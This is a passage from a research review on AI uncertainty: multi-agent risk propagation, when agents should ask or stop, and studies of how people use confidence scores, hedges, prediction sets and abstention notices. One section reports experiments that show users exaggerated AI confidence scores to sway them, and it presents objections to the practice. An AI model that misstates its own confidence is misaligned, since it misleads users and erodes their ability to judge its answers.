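Suppose the receiver's own evidence suggests a 20% risk, so b is −1.39, and δ₀ is −0.5. If the exchange looks like copying, δ₁ might be 2. The receiver's estimated risk is then 24% when the sender's risk is 30%, and 40% when the sender's risk is 60%. If the exchange looks like a correction, δ₁ might be −1, and the estimates for the same two sender risks are 12% and 10%. Some earlier methods assumed that a riskier sender could never lower the receiver's estimated risk.

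Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on systems of four agents, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Its AUROC was on average about 0.05 higher than that of an estimator that saw the final agent's task, role and output but no messages from other agents. When the agents worked in sequence, measuring the sender's risk by carrying risk forward from all earlier steps gave an average AUROC of 0.655, compared with 0.631 when using the previous agent's own score.

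The gain appeared in all nine combinations of model and question set, but a score of 0.655 indicates only a moderate ability to find errors. PropUQ-MAS, an earlier method that always treats the sender's risk as a source of further errors, did better than IE-Prop in some tests of the largest model. IE-Prop also needs the receiver's finished output, so it can help decide which results to review or rerun, but it can't stop the receiver from acting on a bad message.

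### Whether to verify, retry, ask or stop

Even a perfectly calibrated risk score wouldn't be enough to choose the next action. The hospital agent might give a CT scan a probability of 0.51 for any of these reasons, which follow the five sources of uncertainty that Lin and colleagues list:

| Why the agent is unsure | What might help |
|---|---|
| The note asks for "a scan" without naming the type | Ask the doctor |
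| The model doesn't know the relevant guideline | Look it up or pass the case to a specialist |
| The records system returned contradictory results | Repeat the query or check another source |
| An earlier step misread the patient's history | Return to that step and redo the plan |
| Two agents appear to agree, but both relied on the same faulty summary | Check the claims separately |

The wrong response may waste time or create false confidence. If the note is ambiguous, running the model again just produces another guess. If the records system failed briefly, asking the doctor interrupts them for a problem that a second query would probably solve.

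The right response also depends on what happens if the agent is wrong. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may not be. They compare actions using the intervention advantage,

A = E[U | intervene] − E[U | continue],

where U is how good the outcome is and E is its expected value given everything that has happened so far. The agent should intervene when the advantage is positive, with the cost of intervening included in U.

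Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of opening the wrong file and a 20% chance of emailing the wrong person. Opening the wrong file causes a loss of 2 units, emailing the wrong person causes a loss of 50, and asking the user causes a loss of 1 but prevents the error. For the file, the expected loss from continuing is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so asking is 0.6 units worse and the agent should go ahead. For the email, the expected loss is 0.2 × 50 = 10, so asking is 9 units better and the agent should ask. If nobody is available to answer and stopping causes a loss of 3 units through delay, the agent should still open the file but leave the email unsent.

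## How people use the confidence they are shown

A confidence score or hedge can change what people believe without changing what they do, and even when they act differently, the result may not improve. Studies therefore measure different outcomes. Reported trust is how much people say they trust the system, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. Reliance is how often they follow its output. The accuracy of their final decisions is usually the most important outcome.

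A study that measures only reliance, meaning how often people accept a model's output, can't show whether a confidence score improves their decisions. Suppose a model reports "disease" or "no disease" on 100 scans and is right on 80. A doctor who accepts every finding is also right on 80. After the hospital adds a confidence score, the doctor reverses 20 of the findings. If 15 of those were wrong, the doctor is now right on 90 scans. If only 4 were wrong, the number expected from reversing findings at random, the doctor is right on 68. Reliance falls from 100% to 80% in both cases.

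Reported trust is an even weaker guide to whether people make better decisions. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* reports an experiment in which people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) found that people preferred and trusted answers that color-coded every phrase by a factuality score, and said they were easier to check. These findings don't show whether the highlighting improved people's decisions.

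### First impressions of confidence labels

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed 8 chatbot users aged 16 to 29, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, and ran an experiment with 5,151 participants. The interviewees all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One assumed that a highly confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

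In the survey, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

Each participant in the experiment saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was correct or incorrect. Some participants saw high or low confidence expressed as a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence with source icons. Others saw source icons alone or nothing extra.

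On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers received the same two ratings, so the confidence shown affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, and neither had much effect. Confidence labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages, by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations, although most interviewees had preferred percentages.

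After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator made no significant difference to trust, while correctness made a difference of 1.9 standard deviations. People who know whether an answer is right no longer need an estimate, so this result doesn't show that the indicators were useless. The level of confidence still had a small effect. Average trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence signal and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one.

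Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence signals had less influence on medical questions, but the difference in perceived accuracy between high and low confidence didn't vary significantly by topic. Participants judged a single screenshot, couldn't open the sources and had no decision to make, so the experiment measured impressions but not reliance or accuracy.

### What models know and what users think they know

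In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's confidence users pick up from its wording alone. The 301 participants each saw a language model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with confidence scores calculated from the model's token probabilities.

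The table shows how well each set of estimates separated right answers from wrong ones when 122 of the participants saw the models' ordinary explanations:

| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants were only slightly better than chance. Their estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' scores, mostly because participants overestimated how often the models were right. Those who thought they knew the subject did no better. With GPT-3.5, people who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% had a calibration error of 0.29, the same as everyone else.

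The other 179 participants saw responses that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up in wording raised their confidence. The responses also varied in length. On the multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while some responses gave only the phrase and the answer, with no explanation. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence, which was highest with the long ones, but participants were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

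Steyvers and colleagues checked whether better wording would help by selecting the ratings in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low-confidence answer. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

However, participants' own answers were no more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, where they also had to choose an answer, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped them recognize a doubtful answer, but they didn't know enough about the subject to find a better one.

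People can also make poor use of a model that is more accurate than they are. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose even though the explanation didn't improve their accuracy. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have scored much higher by following it every time.

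An AI's certainty can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence in their decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the AI's advice was correct had a smaller effect. But in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people and AI answered questions together, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and its influence depended substantially on the quality of the explanation.

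### Hedged answers

The wording of an answer matters most when people have little else to judge it by. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) showed people phrases a model might use to introduce a trivia answer. They relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's".

Hedges had a weaker effect when people also saw a full answer with sources. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight questions wrong. For two groups, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or from a general perspective ("It's not clear, but").

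| Group | People | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 104 | 3.25 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 92 | 2.91 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| General hedges | 94 | 3.36 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 114 | – | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system and less reliant on it, and raised accuracy. People's beliefs about the system's ability and honesty, another measure of trust, barely changed. General hedges had no statistically significant effect on any of these outcomes compared with no hedges.

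The gain in accuracy is surprising because randomly placed hedges give no information about which answers are wrong. Rejecting answers at random couldn't have produced the gain, because the AI was right half the time. The most likely explanation is that hedges made people check more. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged answers. They also seem to have become more careful in general. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, they answered 43.6% of questions correctly, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge.

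People still relied on the AI too much when it hedged. On the questions the AI got wrong, the first-person group was right 52.0% of the time when the AI hedged, while people without the AI were right 64.7% of the time. However, this AI was wrong on half its answers, which is unusually poor. If it had been right on 90% of questions and people had reacted the same way, those who saw it without hedges would have been right 83% of the time, compared with 77% for people without it.

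Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, adapted this design to test numerical confidence instead of hedges. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were again wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The other three saw it as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step in a diagram of the reasoning, or highlighting on individual words. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

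The displays did change people's behavior. Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The reasoning diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. People who saw it clicked links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% without any uncertainty display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. The model produced the scores itself, and such scores are often too high on wrong answers, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to accurate ones.

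*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested accurate and inaccurate hedges separately. The 210 participants reviewed recordings of an AI choosing puzzle pieces based on a person's descriptions, and decided whether to accept each move. For some participants, the researchers used their knowledge of the correct pieces to place hedges on about half of the AI's wrong moves. Others saw hedges wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high. That uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying errors on these moves (AUROC 0.5).

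The last two columns below are calculated from the two before them. They give the share of moves on which people would respond correctly, by accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one. The AI in the study was right on 36% of moves.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Correct response, AI 36% right | Correct response, AI 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 42% | 68% |
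| Message and exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56% | 71% |
| Description and hedges on actual errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67% | 72% |
| Description and hedges from the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% | 58% |

People who saw only the original message accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A plain description helped them catch errors because they could compare it with what they had asked for. Well-placed hedges helped further. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty mostly made people reject right moves, and the harm would be greater with a better AI because more of its moves would be right. This estimate assumes that people would react to a better AI in the same way. It also counts a request for clarification on a right move as a mistake, though the request may cause only a small delay.

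### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction produces a prediction set, which is a list of possible labels. A larger set indicates more uncertainty, and the labels tell the reader what the alternatives are. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets guaranteed to contain the right answer equally often. Both kinds of set list alternatives, so the advantage probably came from letting the size vary with the model's uncertainty.

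In an invented example, a hospital has 50 easy scans and 50 hard ones. Fixed lists of two diagnoses include the right one for all 50 easy scans and 40 of the hard ones. Varying lists, with one diagnosis for each easy scan and three for each hard one, include it for 48 easy scans and 42 hard ones. Both kinds average two diagnoses per scan and include the right one for 90 of the 100 scans. Suppose that when the right diagnosis is listed, a doctor always picks it if it is the only option, 80% of the time from two options, and 70% of the time from three. The doctor would then make 0.80 × 90 = 72 correct diagnoses with the fixed lists and 48 + 0.70 × 42 ≈ 77 with the varying lists.

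The gain comes entirely from the easy scans, where a shorter list leaves fewer wrong options to pick. A doctor who could pick correctly from two options 95% of the time, and from three 85% of the time, would get 86 right with the fixed lists and 84 with the varying ones. Sets of varying size are therefore most useful when the model can rule out alternatives that would mislead the person. The trial compared two kinds of set, so it doesn't show that a set is better than one answer with a confidence score.

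It is also less clear what a person should do with a set than with a calibrated probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes the best use of a set as underdefined. The set "pneumonia, fluid" from the earlier example doesn't show which condition is more likely, so a doctor can't weigh the probability of each against the harm of missing it.

The doctor may also favor a diagnosis that isn't in the set. Suppose the sets contain the right diagnosis for 80 of 100 patients, and the doctor's own diagnosis is outside the set for 25 of the 100. If 15 of the 20 sets that miss the right diagnosis belong to those 25 patients, only 10 of the 25 have the right diagnosis in their set. A doctor who trusted the 80% figure and always switched to a diagnosis in the set would be wrong for at least 15 of the 25.

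### Why a calibrated score may not be enough

Calibrated scores have a similar weakness, because they are averages over many cases and don't include what a doctor knows about a particular one. Sometimes the doctor's knowledge doesn't help, because it overlaps too much with the information the model uses. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed an AI more often when it showed high confidence, but made no better decisions overall. The participants also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence.

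*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that even a perfectly calibrated score can lead a sensible person to the wrong decision when that person's information partly overlaps with the model's.

Suppose a model estimates the chance of disease from a scan. The doctor sees the same scan and also knows the patient's history. This invented table shows how many of 200 patients have the disease:

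| Doctor's own view | Model's score is 0.40 | Model's score is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects disease | 27 of 30 (90%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Doesn't suspect disease | 13 of 70 (19%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All patients | 40 of 100 (40%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

The bottom row shows that the scores are perfectly calibrated. But when the doctor suspects disease, patients with the lower score are more likely to have it. If the score is high, the doctor and the model may be reacting to the same shadow on the scan, which is sometimes only a scar. If the score is low, the doctor's suspicion probably comes from something in the patient's history that the model never received, which is stronger evidence in this example.

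Now suppose that a missed disease has a loss of 1 and an unnecessary treatment a loss of 4, so treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of disease is above 80%. The best policy is to treat only the 30 patients whom the doctor suspects and the model scores at 0.40:

| Patients treated | Missed disease | Unnecessary treatments | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected, with a score of 0.40 | 83 | 3 | 95 |
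| Nobody | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| All suspected patients | 23 | 23 | 115 |
| Suspected, with a score of 0.70 | 50 | 20 | 130 |

Few doctors would choose the best policy, because it means treating a patient with a low score and not treating a similar patient with a high score. A doctor who becomes more willing to treat as the score rises can do no better than one who treats nobody.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision rule monotone if higher confidence, whether the person's or the model's, never makes the person less likely to choose the positive answer. Let h be the person's confidence that the answer is positive, b the model's, and Y the truth, with Y = 1 for positive. Human-alignment requires, roughly, that

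P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

The true chance must not fall when both confidences rise or stay the same. The top row of the table breaks this condition because the chance falls from 90% to 75%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that every monotone rule is suboptimal when such violations occur, and that a near-optimal monotone rule exists when the model's confidence is aligned.

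Their data suggest that people follow monotone rules. Whatever participants thought before seeing the AI's advice, higher AI confidence moved them further toward the positive answer. The researchers also found violations of alignment in three of their tasks ("Art", "Sarcasm" and "Census"), so the problem occurs outside invented examples too.

The hospital could fix the scores in the example by recording the doctor's opinion first and calibrating the scores separately for suspected and unsuspected patients. The system would then show 0.90 for the 30 patients who should be treated and 0.75 for the other 80 suspected ones, and a doctor who treated everyone above 0.80 would make the best decisions. But this requires enough past cases in which the doctor's first opinion was recorded, and the scores could become wrong again if a new doctor had different habits or the same doctor learned to anticipate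 the model.

### Showing more confidence than the model has

Some people give an AI's advice too little weight, and an exaggerated confidence score might correct for this. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used thousands of past interactions to train a model of how people respond to AI advice, then used that model to adjust the confidence people saw. In tests on four tasks with hundreds of participants, overstating the AI's confidence could improve both the accuracy of people's final answers and their confidence in them.

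Suppose an AI gives a "yes" answer a calibrated probability of 60%, and a person with no extra information starts at 35%. If the person averages the two, they get 47.5% and answer "no". If the display shows 75% instead, the average is 55% and they answer "yes", which raises their chance of being right from 40% to 60%.

The same adjustment would mislead someone who accepts the AI's number as given. If an action is worthwhile only above 70%, that person would act when the real probability is 60%, and so would a program with a threshold of 0.70 that received the exaggerated score. The adjustment therefore has to suit the recipient, and it may stop working when a different person or program receives the output.

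The strongest objection to exaggerating an AI's confidence is that users may find out. Someone who keeps track of answers labeled 75% will eventually notice that only 60% are right, and may start to discount every score, including those that weren't exaggerated. Poelitz and colleagues cite Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that the accuracy people observe affects their acceptance of an AI's answers more than its stated confidence does. Vodrahalli and colleagues call their work an initial exploration. A better result over one set of tasks doesn't show that the benefit would continue over months of use, especially as confident errors can do lasting damage to trust.

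## How people decide when the model abstains

When a model abstains and passes a case to a person, the result depends on what that person decides. Researchers usually estimate that decision from answers people gave earlier without AI, as in the tests of CoDoC. This assumes that people who know a model has abstained decide as they would have without AI.

With a coverage of C, the estimated accuracy of the team is

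C × (model's accuracy on the cases it keeps) + (1 − C) × (person's accuracy on the rest).

In the scan example, the model keeps 600 scans and gets 588 right. Suppose doctors working without AI are right on 90% of the other 400. Together they would get an estimated 588 + 360 = 948 of 1,000 scans right, compared with 908 for the model alone. If learning that the model had abstained lowered the doctors' accuracy to 83%, the total would be 920, and the advantage over the model alone would shrink from 40 scans to 12.

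### Messages about a deferral

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the assumption with photographs from motion-triggered cameras on an African savanna. The task was to decide whether a photograph contained an animal, which could be distant or camouflaged. The researchers set a model to defer about 1% of images. They showed 80 deferred images to each of 198 people recruited online, 20 with each of four messages. By design, the model's prediction was right for half of the images.

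Bondi and colleagues used a deferral notice with only the words "AI model deferred". Another version added the model's prediction, such as "no animal present". The last two figures below are calculated from the averages they report.

| Message shown with the image | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% |
| Model's prediction | about 56% |
| Deferral notice and prediction | about 59% |

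Showing people the notice raised their accuracy, and showing them the prediction lowered it. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the notice as a sign of a hard image and concentrated more, and they suggest measuring response times to test this. Each person saw the notice on only half of the images, so it may also have worked by making those images stand out. Someone whose whole queue is deferred cases would see the notice every time, and its effect could fade.

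The prediction did harm because it influenced people more when it was wrong. Compared with no message, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, while a right one raised it by 5.1. People already tended to agree with the model on the images it got right, so a right prediction had less room to improve their accuracy.

These figures suggest that, if people reacted the same way to a better model, showing its prediction would help more than it hurt once the model was right on more than 8.7/(8.7 + 5.1) = 63% of the deferred images. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their specific results to hold for every dataset or level of expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better with the notice, but the messages affected them in slightly different ways.

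### Clinicians who saw only some predictions

A medical model often makes several predictions about one patient and may abstain on only some of them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied this with 259 clinicians from nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The clinicians read written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so every case required three separate decisions.

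Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for every condition. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any score likely to mislead them. Three of the six cases contained at least one such score.

The researchers chose which predictions to hide by comparing them with the known diagnoses. Only about one in ten of the hidden predictions was right. A hospital couldn't select this well because it wouldn't know the diagnosis yet. The study therefore tests how clinicians respond to an abstention but doesn't measure how well any algorithm decides when to abstain.

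The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was usually wrong. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from working without AI.

| Outcome | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
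| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Healthy findings called disease | 28% | 44%* | 21% |

Wrong predictions clearly harmed the clinicians' decisions. Hiding them brought diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, almost back to its level without AI, but clinicians missed more disease than they did without AI and reported less disease that wasn't there. In a group with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, missed cases would rise from 39 to 46 and false positives would fall from 28 to 21, leaving the total at 67 errors. A simulation that measured only accuracy would therefore not reveal the change.

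The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments is less likely to be. Fewer unneeded treatments didn't offset it. Clinicians missed treatments about as often when the AI abstained as when they saw its wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues consider missed treatments the more serious error, since leaving respiratory failure untreated may do more harm than giving unneeded treatment.

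The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have affected the comparison. However, for the conditions on which the AI showed mostly correct predictions, missed treatments went from 15% without AI to 11% in the group with abstentions. Tiredness should have affected those decisions too, unless the AI's good advice made up for it.

### Why clinicians missed more disease

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took an abstention to mean the patient didn't have the condition. This fits the diagnoses, since clinicians became less willing to report disease. It fits the treatments less well, because clinicians who believed the condition was absent should also have given fewer unneeded treatments. The researchers had tried to prevent this misunderstanding by making clinicians select, before they saw any abstentions, a statement that the model "may or may not believe the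 patient has the condition" and that they should decide for themselves. But a busy clinician may not remember this six cases later.

The other suggestion is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely because it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows a score of 85 for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia, the doctor may settle on heart failure and stop looking. This would explain why an abstention did no such harm in the wildlife study, where each image involved only one question and there was no other prediction to distract from it. If availability bias is the cause, misses should increase most when the AI rates one of the other conditions as likely, and much less when it abstains on all three, which researchers could check.

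These results are explained less well by people thinking harder, which is the reason Bondi and colleagues suggest for why their notice helped. Clinicians did rate the cases as slightly more difficult when the AI abstained (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI). More careful thought should have reduced errors, though doubt might also have made some clinicians hesitate to start a treatment.

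Abstention seemed to affect clinicians less if they had used similar tools in practice. Among the 181 who had never used one, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the AI abstained, compared with a rise from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. The experienced group was older and included more physicians, but professional training alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test these differences for significance because the groups were too small.

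### When hiding a prediction helps

A real model abstains when its confidence is low, but many low-confidence predictions are right. In the scan example, withholding 400 findings protects the doctor from 80 wrong ones but also takes away 320 correct ones.

The clinicians' results give a rough idea of this trade-off. Hiding mostly wrong predictions raised treatment accuracy from 50% to 55%, a gain of 5 points. Showing mostly correct predictions raised it from 76% without AI to 81%, so hiding those would lose about 5 points if clinicians then did as well as they did alone. On these figures, hiding predictions improves decisions only if at least half of them are wrong. If 20% were wrong, as in the scan example, the average change would be

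0.20 × 5 − 0.80 × 5 = −3 points.

The loss would be larger if an abstention also made clinicians miss more disease. The wildlife results agree, with a break-even point at 37% wrong predictions. Both estimates are imprecise and come from settings unlike an ordinary clinic. Still, they support the proposal by Kompa and colleagues to leave a doubtful finding on the screen with a request for a second look, provided that the finding is usually right. Hiding the finding seems best when the model does little better than guessing.

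This applies only when a person decides every case anyway. If the model's answer would otherwise take effect without anyone reading the scan, abstaining means that a person reads it, which may be worth far more than 3 points.

### A lopsided set of deferred cases

People may also respond to the mix of cases they receive. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which one class made up 3.21% of the training images. When the methods deferred a tenth of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the cases in that class. A person reading the deferred cases would therefore see the rare class far more often than in ordinary work.

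To find out how an uneven mix of classes affects people's accuracy, the researchers asked 226 volunteers to classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Some volunteers got equal numbers of each, some got 90% smooth galaxies, and some got 10% smooth galaxies. Average accuracy was 75% with the even mix and 65% and 66% with the uneven ones. All the images came from the same two pools, so the uneven sets didn't contain harder examples.

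The additional errors were on the more common kind of galaxy. Volunteers correctly identified 72% of smooth galaxies when half the images showed smooth galaxies, but 62% when nearly all of them did. Pesenti and colleagues compare this to a student who, after answering "B" five times in a row, changes the next answer because another "B" seems unlikely. In the uneven groups, volunteers who broke a long run of identical answers were more often wrong to do so.

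The mammogram readers described earlier shifted the other way, reporting more cancer when half the exams contained it. They were trained professionals who knew how rare cancer usually is, while the volunteers had no feedback and no reason to expect one kind of galaxy more than the other. A hospital can't tell in advance which way its readers will shift. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that deferred cases may be unevenly split between categories, but they haven't tested whether this helps.

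### Advice that follows an abstention

An abstention can also affect how people treat the model's next answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with help from an AI. One group was told beforehand that the AI would advise only when it judged that its advice would help. For this group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The other group got advice every time.

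On the last two decisions, everyone received sound advice, and the researchers counted how often people changed their answer to follow it:

| Participants | AI always advised | AI had sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their financial skills highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstentions affected self-rated experts and less confident people differently, and the difference is statistically significant. The fall among less confident people could be due to chance. After an abstention, self-rated experts mostly kept following advice as often as before, not more often, while those who got advice every time followed it less and less. The effect of abstentions varied with people's self-rated skill but not with their accuracy.

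Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to lower mental effort, because experts who had seen abstentions rated the task as less tiring. But in their own analysis, lower effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of a 15-point difference, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

The abstentions were random and the advice was always good, so following more of it could never lead anyone to a worse answer. With a model that makes mistakes, being more willing to accept its advice would help only if the answers it did give were reliable. The experiment lasted about 15 minutes and didn't compare different explanations for the missing advice.

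### People's own willingness to say "I don't know"

A person who receives a deferred case may not know the answer either. They can sometimes ask a colleague or order another test, but only if they recognize the limits of their own knowledge. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that an AI that always answers makes people much less likely to recognize those limits.

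In five experiments, 3,132 people could answer or decline six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. Some could consult an AI, and in the last experiment its answer appeared automatically. In three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing. The table gives the share of questions people declined.

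| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, with payments | AI, with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of payments at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer always shown | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The researchers had built the questions to make the AI fail, and it was nearly always wrong. Without payments, people with the AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some people must therefore have given up a right answer, or one they would have reached, for the AI's wrong one. In the second experiment, people with the AI reported an average confidence of 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

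Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the result can't reflect sensible delegation because the AI was unreliable, but participants had no way of knowing that it was. Someone who expects an AI to be right more often than not has good reason to answer, and three stronger models the researchers checked often got all but the hardest question right. The experiments show how completely an available answer can replace a person's own doubt, but they don't measure how often this does harm when the AI is usually correct.

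Payments helped somewhat in the third experiment. People asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. But they still got 76% wrong and declined only 8%, losing an average of 6 cents per question, so they would have done much better by declining everything. People without the AI got 27% right, declined 41%, and lost an average of about half a cent per question.

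None of these experiments included an AI that abstained. If the AI had declined the questions it couldn't answer, people might have kept more of their own caution, since they would have had no confident answer to adopt. This is a guess, and the clinicians' results suggest that people don't simply return to their usual habits when an AI abstains.

### What an abstention message should say

Suppose a model reads a chest X-ray and gives a score for heart failure but none for pneumonia. If the screen leaves the pneumonia field blank, the doctor can't tell whether the model found nothing, failed to run or withheld a doubtful result. The message therefore has to state that the model abstained. It should also make clear that the abstention isn't evidence against pneumonia, give the cause if it is known, and explain what the doctor should do next.

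Researchers have tested only some of these elements:

| Element | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A notice that the model abstained | Bondi and colleagues tested it, and it raised accuracy on wildlife images |
| The model's doubtful prediction | Bondi and colleagues tested it, and it lowered accuracy when half of the predictions were wrong |
| A statement that no opinion is implied | Jabbour and colleagues explained this beforehand, but every clinician with hidden predictions got the explanation |
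| The reason for abstaining | No test of different reasons; Wolczynski and colleagues explained only a general policy |
| What to do next | Advice from reviewers, without a test |
| The likely mix of deferred cases | A suggestion by Pesenti and colleagues, without a test |

The statement that abstention implies no opinion is the most urgent to test, because missed treatments rose in that study even though clinicians had read it. They read it before the cases, and the screen for each patient showed only "the model defers to you". A fuller message beside the missing score could read, "No estimate for pneumonia. This does not make pneumonia less likely. Assess it separately." A trial could compare the two messages and count missed treatments as well as overall accuracy.

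Knowing why the model abstained would help the doctor choose between a new image and a second reader. But a wrong reason could lead to the wrong choice, and the results from Ling and colleagues show that a language model's own explanation for abstaining can be wrong. It seems safer to display a reason only when separate software has checked it, for example by measuring blur, and otherwise to state that the cause is unknown.

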